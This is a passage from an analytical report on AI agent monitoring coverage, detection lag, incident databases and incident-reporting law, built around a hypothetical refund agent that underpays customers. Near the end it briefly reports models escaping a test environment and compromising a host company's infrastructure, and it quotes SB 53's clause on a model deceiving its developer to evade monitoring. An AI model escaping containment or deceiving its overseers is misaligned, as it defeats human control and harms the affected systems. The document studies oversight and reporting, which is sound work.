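Companies rarely publish their monitoring coverage, so most of the evidence comes from surveys. For *State of Observability 2026* (2026), Splunk surveyed 2,050 people who work in IT operations and engineering. Young (2026), in *Announcing the 2026 Observability Forecast*, introduces a survey of 2,575 IT and engineering staff by the software company New Relic and the research firm Enterprise Technology Research. Dynatrace's *The pulse of agentic AI* (2026) reports a survey of 919 senior leaders involved in agent projects, conducted in November and December 2025. Monte Carlo (2026) surveyed 165 people who build and run agents, along with 95 engineering leaders. The accounting and consulting firm EY surveyed 1,754 business and government leaders in July and August 2026 for *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026).

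The news article *Avoid the hidden costs of AI agents* (IT-Online, 2026) gives figures for Splunk, and an Under30CEO article gives figures for New Relic.

| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Splunk, via IT-Online | They are effective at seeing when AI hallucinates | 58% |
| Splunk, via IT-Online | They can't measure things like response quality | 56% |
| New Relic, via Young | They run agents in production with no monitoring | 25% |
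| New Relic, via Under30CEO | They monitor agentic systems | 44% |
| Dynatrace | They record comprehensive logs and traces to validate agents | 27% |
| Dynatrace | They use logging, metrics and traceability tools to monitor agents | 52% |
| Monte Carlo | Their systems are easy to trace from end to end (builders only) | 47% |
| EY | They apply live monitoring to most or all agents | 52% |
| EY | They can monitor, detect and recover across most or all agents | 6% |

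These figures are compatible because they come from different questions. Dynatrace got both the 27% and the 52% from the same 919 people, whom it asked separately how they validate agents and how they monitor them. The answers differ by 25 percentage points. Dynatrace's margin of error of 3.2 points covers only sampling error.

The figures depend just as much on where the threshold is set. EY's figure drops from 52% to 6% when an organisation must also be able to detect errors and recover from them. Elastic, which sells search and monitoring software, found that 85% of teams planned to monitor their language models but only 8% had finished setting this up.

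Surveys also differ in whom they leave out. New Relic's 25% is a share of all the organisations surveyed, including another 25% that either hadn't deployed agents or didn't plan to monitor them, two very different situations. Excluding that group, a third run agents unmonitored. In Dynatrace's survey, only 1% said they didn't monitor communication between agents. But its respondents were leaders of agent projects, and the methods they could choose from included reading messages by hand, so an organisation that reads ten messages a month would count as monitoring.

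Staff who build agents may also know things their managers don't. Monte Carlo found that 62% of leaders but only 52% of builders said they had automated rollbacks or kill switches for agents.

The most reassuring figure is hard to interpret because Dynatrace describes it in two ways. It reports that people verify 69% of agents' decisions, but elsewhere it says that people validate decisions at more than two thirds of the organisations. An organisation where people check one decision in a hundred could count towards those two thirds. Only 47% of respondents listed human review of outputs among their validation measures.

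Most of the sponsors sell monitoring software (Splunk, New Relic, Dynatrace and Monte Carlo) or assurance and consulting (EY), so they have a commercial reason to ask questions that reveal a gap and to put the widest one in the headline. This makes their choice of questions suspect, but it doesn't make the answers false. Dynatrace published its 69% figure even though it might suggest that customers are coping.

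### Where activity drops out

Surveys suggest that one part of the coverage formula, the share of activity by known agents, is doubtful at many organisations. In a survey of 202 technology and security leaders for the security company Cequence, 47% lacked a reliable inventory of their agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds that 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* reports on a survey of 418 IT and security professionals. Although 68% were confident that they could monitor their agents, 82% had discovered agents they hadn't known about, and 41% had done so more than once. Token Security, which sponsored the survey, sells security for agents.

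In the Cequence survey, 46% couldn't easily produce a complete record of a given agent's actions over the previous 30 days.

Somebody also has to be responsible for checking. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 38% of respondents to Splunk's survey had no clear ownership of AI monitoring, and 42% said their main difficulty was that another team was responsible for it. About half said their monitoring tools weren't built for AI, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations*.

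None of the surveys measured sensitivity. The 58% who said they were effective at seeing hallucinations were judging themselves, and more than half of the same sample couldn't measure response quality. Respondents who can't measure the quality of answers would struggle to know whether they catch most of the bad ones.

These results can't be used in the formula, because they are shares of organisations in three different samples, and the formula needs successive shares of the same actions. Multiplying the 53% that have an inventory, the 54% that can produce a record, the 52% that monitor most agents and the 58% that catch errors gives a meaningless figure of about 9%.

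EY's survey found that 99% of organisations had an agent issue or near miss in the past year. That figure doesn't show how much harm occurred either, because it includes wrong actions that somebody blocked, and the survey didn't measure severity.

### Whether coverage is falling

A survey taken once can't establish how fast anything is changing, but the language around these surveys suggests a trend. In the headline announcing a survey of executives in September, EY (2026) said autonomous AI "outpaces oversight". IT-Online describes the urge to deploy agents as outpacing the ability to monitor them.

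None of these surveys has published the same measure of agent monitoring for two dates. Splunk's 2025 edition surveyed 1,855 people in nine countries, according to Digital IT News' *Splunk’s State of Observability Report Highlights AI Impact*. Cisco (2025), which owns Splunk, presented one main finding on AI that year: nearly half of respondents thought monitoring AI had made their jobs harder. This question differs from asking whether they can catch a hallucination. Dynatrace's report was its first on agents, and EY's survey of 1,754 leaders was the first of its kind.

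EY published two other surveys on the subject in 2026, but they asked different people about different things and don't form a series. In February, EY polled 500 leaders of US technology companies. *Autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (EY, 2026) reports that 52% of departments' AI projects there ran without formal approval or oversight. The September survey covered 202 decision-makers at large US public companies. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) reports that 98% of them had an AI governance policy, while 26% couldn't detect unauthorised agents. In the same survey, 52% reported live monitoring, which matches the February figure only by coincidence.

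The February poll asked about pace directly, and 78% of leaders said adoption was outpacing their ability to manage the risks. This is better evidence for premise 2 than a single measurement of coverage, because it is about change. However, the poll covers AI in general, and leaders may have that impression because agents are spreading fast, without knowing what share of the agents' work anyone checks.

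New Relic's forecast comes closest to something that could become a time series. Young compares outage costs and the number of monitoring tools with the previous year, but gives no earlier figure for agent monitoring. Respondents expected the share of organisations monitoring agentic systems to rise from 44% to 77% within a year, so repeating the question in 2027 would show whether they were right. The survey would still count organisations rather than agents, so a company that began monitoring one agent and deployed ten unmonitored ones would raise the survey's figure while its number of unmonitored agents grew.

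Premise 2 is therefore plausible but unproven. There is good evidence that many organisations can't see everything their agents do, but almost no evidence on whether the share they can see is rising or falling.

### From the harmful action to its discovery

Even a check that finds an error may find it too late to prevent much harm. **Detection lag** is the time from a harmful action to its discovery by someone able to respond. It ends with discovery, which is often much earlier than disclosure to the people affected or the public. Suppose the refund agent starts reading an outdated policy on January 1:

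| Date | Event | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| January 1 | The agent makes its first underpayment | Occurrence |
| March 3 | It underpays the customer with the cracked lamp | Occurrence |
| April 2 | The customer notices the missing $4 | Not yet discovery by someone who can fix the agent |
| April 5 | An employee reads the customer's complaint | Discovery |
| June 30 | The shop writes to everyone it underpaid | Disclosure |

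The lag is 33 days for the lamp refund but 94 days for the first underpayment. At 10,000 errors a year, the agent would have underpaid about 2,600 customers by April 5. Someone who knew only the disclosure date might think the problem began in June.

A shop that takes random samples can estimate how many errors will get through before a check flags one. If errors are independent of each other, the average number up to and including the first one flagged is

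1 / (coverage × sensitivity)

If the shop checks 1% of refunds with a sensitivity of 60%, an average of about 167 customers will be underpaid before it detects the error. At 27 errors a day, that takes about six days. If the agent made the error only once a week, it would take more than three years. About the same number of customers would lose money, but the shop might have deleted the early traces by then. The estimate assumes that every underpayment has the same chance of being sampled, so it wouldn't hold if they all came from an agent the shop didn't know about, because the shop's checks would never find one.

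Average detection times can mislead because they usually leave out harmful actions that nobody has detected. In the earlier example, the company could flag 84 of the 500 harmful actions within a day and report a median detection time of one day. There is no median yet for all 500, because more than half remain undetected.

Existing figures mostly measure how fast organisations notice obvious trouble. Splunk reports that 86% of respondents saw improved detection times thanks to agentic AI, but those agents were detecting IT problems. New Relic's respondents took an average of 41 minutes to detect major outages, according to Under30CEO. An agent that underpays customers is less obvious than an outage because it otherwise keeps working normally.

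The Cequence survey did ask about agents, and only 32.2% of respondents said they could automatically detect and contain an action outside an agent's scope within minutes, while 54.5% said they would need hours and manual work. These figures are respondents' estimates of what they could do, and a small underpayment might not look like an out-of-scope action.

Customers may often be the first to notice problems. Among the builders Monte Carlo surveyed, 52% said they discovered problems through customer complaints. In the Cequence survey, only 3.5% said that customers or partners were usually the first to tell them about out-of-scope behaviour. The surveys asked about different problems, and Monte Carlo's 52% may include builders who usually discover problems in other ways. Both figures could overstate how often complaints reveal small harms, because a customer who doesn't notice that four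 dollars are missing won't complain.

### Real-time failure detection

The shop could nearly eliminate the lag by checking each refund before it goes out. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a 2025 proposal whose authors include researchers at OpenAI and Microsoft, defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that tracks an agent as it works, flags anomalies, and either stops the agent or calls in a person. The proposal focuses on agents at levels 3 to 5 on a scale of influence over digital environments. These agents inherit the underlying model's errors and can add new ones that compound over several steps.

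Three factors determine how strong the detection should be. The stakes are how serious a failure could be, reversibility is how easily someone can undo it, and affordances are what the agent's design allows it to do. The refund agent scores differently on each:

| Factor | Calls for stronger detection | Calls for less | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Access to sensitive personal or financial data, tasks that affect health, changes to critical code | Scheduling, summaries, writing web content | Fairly high, if it can read payment details |
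| Reversibility | Payments, deleted records, sent messages | Work in a test environment | Low, because it pays customers and writes to them |
| Affordances | Choosing and combining tools freely, memory that lasts between sessions | Fixed tools and workflows | Limited, unless the shop gives it long-term memory |

On this reading, the refund agent warrants real-time checks even though each of its mistakes is minor. This helps with small harms, because ranking agents by the severity of a single error would put the refund agent near the bottom. Many small harms would still receive little attention, however. For example, an agent that writes slightly misleading product descriptions has low stakes on this scale, but it might mislead thousands of customers.

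Partnership on AI recommends layers of checks because no single control will catch everything. The shop could compare the amount with the policy before the payment, stop the agent during the run if a policy search failed, and check across several steps whether the reason the customer gave matches the rule the agent applied.

Most organisations seem to fall short of this. In the Cequence survey, 34.2% checked whether an agent had authority for an action at the moment it acted. The Paypers reports that when an agent goes beyond its scope, 11% of respondents block the action automatically, 38% require human approval and 24% only require a log entry. Stopping the agent can also be difficult. EY found that 65% of organisations could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately, and 36% of Monte Carlo's respondents couldn't disable or roll back a failing agent within minutes.

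Cost is the main objection. Partnership on AI acknowledges that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent. For the shop, that would be roughly two cents a refund, or $10,000 a year. With a sensitivity of 60%, the check would prevent 6,000 of the 10,000 underpayments and return $24,000 to customers. The shop would be $34,000 worse off, because it would pay for both the check and the larger refunds, though it may still want the check to avoid complaints and legal trouble. If the agent overpaid customers instead, the same check would save the shop money.

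False alarms would be less of a problem here than in the million-action example. If the check wrongly stopped 0.5% of the 490,000 correct refunds, it would delay about 2,450 customers a year, but about 71% of its alerts would be real. That share is higher because underpayments are 40 times as common among refunds as harmful actions are in that example. A simple program that compared the amounts could cost much less and make fewer mistakes.

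Real-time checks can't replace later reviews, because a pattern such as lower refunds for customers who write "cracked" is visible only across many cases.

### A coverage report for each quarter

An organisation could publish the main numbers on a single page. With the million-action example filled in and a few further invented results, it might look like this:

| Line | Result | How to obtain it |
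|---|---|---|
| Completed actions | 1,000,000 | Count them in the systems that agents change, not in the agents' own logs |
| By known agents | 80% | Match each action to the list of agents |
| Recorded | 70% of those | Count only traces with enough detail to judge the action |
| Checked | 50% of those | Report checks by people and by programs separately |
| Sensitivity | 60%, range 50–70% | Plant 100 errors in test copies and see how many the checks flag |
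| False alerts | 1,400 | Have a person decide each alert |
| Harm that occurred | 500, range 240–920 | Audit 20,000 random actions and scale up the 10 harmful ones |
| Harm detected | 80 | Count the alerts that reviewers confirmed |
| Harm reported | 12 | Count the cases disclosed to customers or authorities |
| Found within 7 and 30 days | 9% and 14% of estimated harm | Compare the dates of the action and its discovery |
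| Causes established | 30 of 80 | Count only causes that someone tested, such as by replay |

The report should break these lines down by type of action and level of risk, because a total would hide the difference between the shop's refunds and its product descriptions. It should also show how many cases the organisation learned about from its own checks, how many from its staff and how many from its customers.

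The ranges are wide because serious errors are rare in this example. An auditor who spent five minutes on each of the 20,000 actions would need nearly 1,700 hours to find about ten harmful ones. Refund errors would be much easier to measure, because at an error rate of 2%, a random sample of 1,000 refunds would contain about 20 underpayments and take about 83 hours to check. Testing with planted errors takes less work than a large audit, but planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so an organisation should add real errors that its monitoring missed to the test whenever it finds them.

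A company could also manipulate the results. A program that reviewed and approved every record would raise the checked share to 100%, and only the sensitivity line would show the problem. Dropping low-quality traces from the denominator would similarly inflate the recorded share. An outside auditor should therefore be able to repeat the count from the payment system and choose the random sample.

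Publishing exact weaknesses could help someone exploit them. The organisation could instead publish rounded figures for broad types of action and show the auditor the details.

Two reports would be enough for a first test of premise 2 if they used the same definitions. If the company introduced a better check between them, it should run the old and new checks on the same sample of actions. Otherwise, a rise in detected harm from 80 to 120 could mean that its agents had become worse or that its checks had improved.

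## What incident databases count

A company can audit its own agents, but outsiders depend mostly on public reports. Several organisations collect reports of AI harms in databases, but according to premise 5, these databases would not reveal an accumulation of small harms. The databases publish their methods, so anyone can check at which step the refund error would be left out.

### From an event to an entry

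The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public archive of harms involving AI, launched in 2020. People submit news articles, court filings and other public documents, and editors decide what to do with them. Each document becomes a report, and all reports about the same event share one incident number. The editors don't independently establish whether every allegation is true. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, set five conditions for a new incident:

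1. The source describes a specific event or a traceable series of events.
2. It identifies an AI system, though not necessarily the exact model.
3. The harm probably wouldn't have happened in the same way without the system.
4. Somebody suffered harm or nearly did.
5. At least one source supports the essential facts.

Financial loss counts as harm, and the guide sets no minimum amount. But editors normally exclude "ordinary customer inconvenience" unless there is evidence that it led to further meaningful effects. They also normally exclude aggregate claims that nobody can break down into identifiable events. Editors record some of this material as "issues", the AIID's category for hazards and recurring concerns not yet tied to an event.

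The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor relies on software instead of submissions. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor then looks for AI incidents and hazards among events covered by reputable outlets. Ledford (2025) reports in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* that software also classified the harms and took each entry's headline and summary from the news site with the highest traffic rank.

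The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its incidents from the AIID and uses a language model to classify the reports by risk, cause and severity. The model rates severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) separately for each of ten types of harm.

Severity is hard to judge, even for people. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten incidents, and their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Several models matched the experts' final, agreed ratings at least as closely as the experts had initially matched each other, but that initial agreement was weak. MIT plans to reclassify the whole database with a better model, so its severity trends could change even if no new incidents are added.

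Newer registries cover agents specifically. The *Agent Incident Registry*, run by the AI security company Enkrypt AI, requires a retrieved source and a word-for-word quotation for every record. It separates events in the wild from safety failures, disclosed vulnerabilities and research demonstrations. A separate flag shows whether a real party suffered real consequences, so a researcher's proof that an attack would work isn't counted as a harm.

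| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | MIT tracker | Agent Incident Registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Source** | Public documents, mostly news | News articles | AIID reports | Public sources about agents |
| **Selection** | Editors | Software | AIID editors | Enkrypt AI |
| **Near misses** | Incidents, if something outside the system prevented the harm | Hazards | Same as AIID | Recorded without the harm flag |
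| **Severity** | Detailed harm codes for some incidents | Automatic classification of harms | 1 to 5 for each type of harm | Harm or no harm |
| **Several reports of one event** | One incident | One cluster of articles | Same as AIID | One permanent number per record |

If an employee corrects the refund before approving the payment, the OECD classes the near miss as a hazard. The AIID counts a near miss only if something independent of the system prevented the harm, such as a bank employee who stops a victim of a voice-cloning scam from sending money. The shop's approval step is a built-in safeguard that worked as designed, so the AIID would probably leave out the corrected refund.

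Sometimes it isn't clear whether an incident harmed anyone. The AI Incident Database shows the results of an early exercise in which coders classified 100 of its incidents. They found that 41 caused harm and 15 were near misses, but they couldn't tell for the other 44.

### The refund in each database

As the story stands, the customer hasn't noticed the missing four dollars, so there is no source for anyone to submit.

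If the customer notices that the refund is four dollars short and complains on social media, the OECD monitor still won't record the complaint, because it draws on news outlets. The AIID accepts a first-hand post when it is the only direct evidence, but the post must show that an AI system was involved, and the customer knows only that the refund was too small. Even if the shop had announced that an agent handles its refunds, an editor could reasonably treat a four-dollar dispute as ordinary inconvenience. Enkrypt AI's rule on real consequences seems easier to satisfy, but it also requires a source that describes what the agent did.

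Suppose a journalist obtains the shop's records and reports that its agent underpaid 10,000 customers by a total of $40,000. All four databases could include this. The AIID's editors would have a known deployment and traceable transactions, the OECD's software would have a cluster of articles, and MIT's model would have an AIID entry to rate. But each database would probably add only one entry, so anyone counting entries would count the 10,000 losses as one incident, the same as a single deepfake or car crash.

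Merging makes sense for an archive, since 10,000 nearly identical pages would be useless to readers. The AIID can also record separate events as "variants" if they involve the same system, similar causes and similar harms. If another shop had the same trouble with the same agent, an editor could link the two cases, but only if somebody reported the second one.

### Latest counts and the trend

Ledford downloaded 721 incidents from the AIID in August 2024, and Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) downloaded 962 the following March for *From Incidents to Insights*. The tracker built on the AIID now covers 1,600, according to MIT's *How is AI harming us?*. Editors add older events to the database, so the increase between two downloads isn't the number of new harms in that period.

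Booth (2026) writes in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that reports of incidents rose 50% year on year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. Daniel Atherton, an AIID editor and co-author of the guide, told Booth that the increase partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI. He added that journalists cover only some incidents, and people submit only some of those to the database.

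His caution matters because the count combines two quantities:

reported incidents = incidents that occurred × share that became entries

Two annual rises of 50% multiply the number of entries by 2.25. This could happen because incidents more than doubled while the share recorded stayed at, say, 1%, or because incidents stayed constant while the share recorded rose from 1% to 2.25%. Both probably contributed, but we can't tell from the count how much each did.

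Changes in method can also produce a trend. The OECD's monitor changed its method in November 2024 (*Event Registry data* describes the earlier one), so a comparison across that date may partly reflect the change. The AIID's rules have also changed. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues wrote in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that editors chose to include harms to society even where no individual harm was visible. Under the 2026 guide, editors are to treat a statistical disparity as an issue until someone identifies the events behind it.

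The mix of incidents has shifted towards deliberate misuse. Booth reports that incidents of malicious AI use, particularly for scams and disinformation, have risen eightfold since 2022. MIT finds that systems for generating video, voice or images now account for around half of reported incidents, while the share caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. The refund error would fall into that last category, but a smaller share doesn't mean fewer errors. If a database has 50 such failures and 50 deepfakes one year, and 50 failures and 200 deepfakes the next, the share of failures drops from 50% to 20%.

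There is no reliable figure for the share of incidents that involve agents. The AIID has a tag for "AI agent systems", which editors may use only with evidence of consequential action over several steps. The October 2026 guide expanded the vocabulary for such systems but doesn't require editors to go back through old incidents, so a rise in tagged cases could reflect more tagging rather than more incidents. Many sources also give too little detail to identify the system. Since 2023, more than a third of incidents have involved an unknown developer, according to Booth.

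A registry devoted to agents doesn't give the share of AI incidents that involve agents, because it leaves out all other incidents. Enkrypt AI's registry also includes self-driving systems, so its total would be higher than one limited to agents that work through software tools.

### Which harms go missing

**News value** is the most obvious filter. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, analysed 499 incidents from the AIID and the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC). They warn that sensational or easily understood harms, such as deepfake impersonations, may be over-reported. Atherton and McGregor expect too many cases from wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language media, and too few that happen inside private organisations or look like ordinary administration. A refund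 that is four dollars short is an example of the last kind.

In a study of harms to workers, Ledford found 600 US incidents in the OECD monitor from January 2023 to August 2024 in which the monitor's software had listed workers as affected. They were concentrated in arts and entertainment, where the Hollywood strikes had attracted heavy coverage. The monitor classified 35% of the 600 as future threats, compared with 25% of all its incidents, so many of the entries described something that might happen to workers.

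The AIID had no label for workers. Ledford searched its reports for words such as "hiring" and "scheduling", read the matches and judged that 57 of the 721 incidents concerned labour. The searches were unreliable. All six incidents that matched "scheduling" were relevant, but only 11 of the 33 that matched "compensation" were. The 600 and the 57 can't be compared directly, because they cover different periods and places and are based on different definitions.

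Even a complete set of news stories about AI and work would miss many small losses. If the shop's rota agent regularly left one employee an hour short, the employee might blame a manager, and the loss would look like an ordinary payroll dispute.

**Victims who don't know that an AI was involved** can't report an AI incident, even if they understand their loss. This problem probably affects agents more than chatbots, because someone who uses a chatbot knows it is there. Most of the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. Deepfakes are different because the use of AI is usually the main subject of the story.

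Most incidents that Li and colleagues studied harmed people who had not used the AI system. An earlier analysis of 639 incidents, which included older kinds of AI, found that the vast majority of victims were users. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI. They may be right, but a change in what journalists find interesting could also contribute.

**Firms that settle quietly** keep detected cases out of the databases. If the customer complains, the cheapest response is to send four dollars and an apology. The customer is satisfied, and the shop has no reason to tell anyone else, including the other 9,999 customers. Nobody knows how often this happens, because a successful quiet settlement leaves no public trace. Companies also seem to say little about cases that are already public. Richards and colleagues found that only 48 of the 962 AIID incidents had a tagged response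 from a responsible organisation. Li and colleagues add that people may hide unauthorised use of AI at work, which keeps such cases rare in the databases even if they are common in practice.

Harms that don't stem from a specific event are the hardest to fit into any incident database. The AIID and AIAAIC both define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC specifies that it should be sudden. Li and colleagues conclude that harms that build up over time are unlikely to appear in either. Their examples include the loss of human creativity and critical thinking, which can be measured only over months or years. They also note that dependence, isolation and weaker thinking skills may mainly affect users, so the finding that most harm falls on people other than users might change if databases could capture these harms.

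Incident databases do record some gradual harms once an investigation or scandal has brought them into the news. The AIID has a single entry for the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which thousands of families were wrongly accused of fraud, partly because of an algorithm. Paeth and colleagues use it to show how unclear the start and end of such an incident can be. Nobody knows exactly when the faulty components entered the process, and the harm continued after the accusations because many children went into foster care.

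The refund error falls between these cases. Each underpayment is a separate event with a date and an amount, so an incident database could record it. It goes unrecorded because nobody notices it, nobody connects it to AI, or nobody thinks it worth reporting. A user's slow loss of skill would go unrecorded even if everyone knew about it, unless someone could point to a specific event.

### What the entries can establish

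One well-documented entry is enough to show that a type of failure can happen outside a laboratory. If a newspaper documented the shop's underpayments, that kind of error would no longer be hypothetical. This helps support premise 3, which claims only that such harms exist.

Several entries together can show how harm happens. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used AIID reports to identify six mechanisms through which AI deployment leads to harm. In court cases, Li and colleagues repeatedly found that a model had invented information and a lawyer or other user had then failed to check it. Preventing either mistake would have prevented the harm. Companies can use a pattern like this to choose precautions even if nobody knows how common it is.

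Media reports give limited detail because reporters rarely see a system's logs. Richards and colleagues note that critics find most of these reports too thin for developers to learn how to avoid the same failure. They cite one exception, the first pedestrian death caused by an autonomous vehicle, in which a researcher identified 24 sources of risk. Regulators had investigated that crash and published their findings, which doesn't happen with four-dollar errors.

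News reports are better evidence of who responded. Richards and colleagues found that incidents with a clearly identifiable company behind them did not reliably lead to more accountability. Many cases involving large technology firms drew few or no formal responses, whereas deepfakes by unknown people produced the strongest demands for legislation. They also found tentative evidence that organisations harmed in an incident received more substantial responses than individual users did. If that holds for agents, a shop that loses money to its supplier's agent may get an investigation when an individual customer would get only a standard reply.

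Incident databases can't give a rate of harm because they contain neither the number of harms that occurred nor the exposure, meaning how much the systems were used. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to present counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure. Knowing the exposure still wouldn't be enough. If the AIID listed three refund errors and agents had paid 100 million refunds, dividing one by the other would give the number of listed errors per refund, which leaves out any errors that were never listed.

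CSET also reports that the risk of harm has correlated only weakly with how capable a model is. Incidents in the databases prove that simple, single-purpose systems have caused harm. But the correlation among reported incidents could differ from the correlation among all incidents if journalists cover failures of simple systems more or less readily than failures of advanced ones.

A database's count of harms may include some that didn't occur. When a report left the outcome unclear, Li and colleagues coded the worst case. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down, and the researchers assumed the decision was wrong. Coding the worst case helps identify possible harms, but it makes the figures unsuitable for estimating actual loss.

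### Estimating the missing cases from overlap

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Researchers have used the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many cases of a disease are missing from medical records. In principle, it could also be used to estimate how many incidents are missing from incident databases.

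Suppose one database has 400 incidents, another has 300, and 120 appear in both. The second database contains 30% of the first one's incidents. If it also contains 30% of all incidents, its 300 entries imply a total of 1,000:

estimated total = entries in A × entries in B / entries in both = 400 × 300 / 120 = 1,000

The two databases have 580 different incidents between them, so about 420 are missing from both. This estimate assumes that the databases cover the same kind of event over the same period and that researchers match entries correctly. It also assumes that an incident's presence in one database does not affect its chance of appearing in the other, and that all incidents have a similar chance of being recorded.

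Matching entries is difficult when databases group harms into incidents differently. The AIID might have one entry for all the shop's underpayments, while another database has an entry for each complaint. If researchers missed 20 of the 120 matches in the example, the estimate would rise from 1,000 to 1,200. They would also have to remove the OECD monitor's hazards first, because the AIID doesn't count most of them as incidents. Li and colleagues left the monitor out of their study partly because its definition was broader.

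A bigger problem is that the formula assumes the two databases collect incidents independently. The MIT tracker is the most extreme case, because every incident in it comes from the AIID. If the tracker and the AIID contained the same 1,600 incidents, the formula would give 1,600 × 1,600 / 1,600 = 1,600, which implies that no incidents are missing. The AIID and the OECD monitor select their entries separately, but both depend heavily on the news, so both are likely to include widely covered incidents and miss those that no journalist covers.

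For small harms, this makes the estimate almost worthless. Suppose agents cause 10,200 harms in a year, of which 200 reach the news and 10,000 are underpayments that don't. Each of two databases independently picks up half of the newsworthy cases, so each has 100 entries and they share 50. The formula gives

100 × 100 / 50 = 200

The estimate equals the number of harms that reached the news. It is double the count in each database, so it appears to correct for missing data, but it omits all 10,000 underpayments.

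The estimate barely improves if the small harms have a slight chance of discovery. If each underpayment had a one-in-a-thousand chance of entering each database, both databases would gain about ten entries, and almost none would appear in both. The estimate would rise to about 242, still less than 3% of the true total. Statisticians can use three or more lists to correct for some kinds of dependence, but no number of lists can reveal cases that have no chance of entering any of them.

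Lists that don't rely on the news would be better. The shop could compare the complaints it receives with the refunds that customers dispute through their banks. But both lists would still leave out customers who don't notice that four dollars are missing. A random audit of refunds avoids this problem because it checks payments whether or not a customer noticed an error.

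## Reporting thresholds and rules for grouping incidents

The shop would learn of its underpayments from a random audit, but it might not have to tell anyone else. Premise 3, that some agents cause harms too small to trigger a report or an investigation, depends on which rule applies. Laws on AI incidents are the obvious ones to check first. An error that causes a loss below their thresholds can still break other laws, and the shop owes the customer $4 whether or not it has to report the error.

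### The EU AI Act

Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to certain outcomes, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes. Any one of them is enough, as *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) points out. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the deadlines, which run from when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident:

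| Outcome | Latest time to report |
|---|---|
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to a person's health | 15 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days, or 2 if the infringement is widespread |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |

Only providers of high-risk AI systems have to report, and the refund agent is unlikely to be one of these systems. Even if it were, a missing four dollars is not serious harm to property, so the provider would not have to report the error.

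The outcome on fundamental rights doesn't include the word "serious", so a high-risk system's infringement of a protected right can be reportable even if the loss is minor. For example, if an agent that screens job applicants unlawfully rejected one person because of her age, its provider might have to report that single case.

Article 73 is formally in force in December 2026, but it probably has little practical effect yet. It began to apply on August 2, 2026, the Act's general start date. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) kept that date for Article 73 but postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and set most of their providers' duties. Those rules now start on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

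The Commission was supposed to publish guidance on Article 73 by August 2025. It released a draft that September, and Latvia's central bank still listed the guidance as a draft in August 2026. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, argue that the draft assumes an incident is one system failing on one occasion. They cite pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to each other and raised prices without explicit coordination. They also object that users, researchers and civil society groups have no structured way to report incidents.

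### Rules for developers of the largest models

The AI Act separately requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), the draft guidance on Article 73, doesn't cover this duty. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes how developers that sign it should manage systemic risks, including by reporting incidents. Its safety chapter lists four areas of high risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. The code has limited legal effect, and a developer that follows it isn't presumed to have complied with the Act.

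Even a dramatic incident may be hard to fit into these rules. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI informed the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

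California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
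2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property losses. The model must also have helped to create or release a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. Underpayments of $4 each would exceed the financial threshold only if there were more than 250 million of them and they counted as a single incident.

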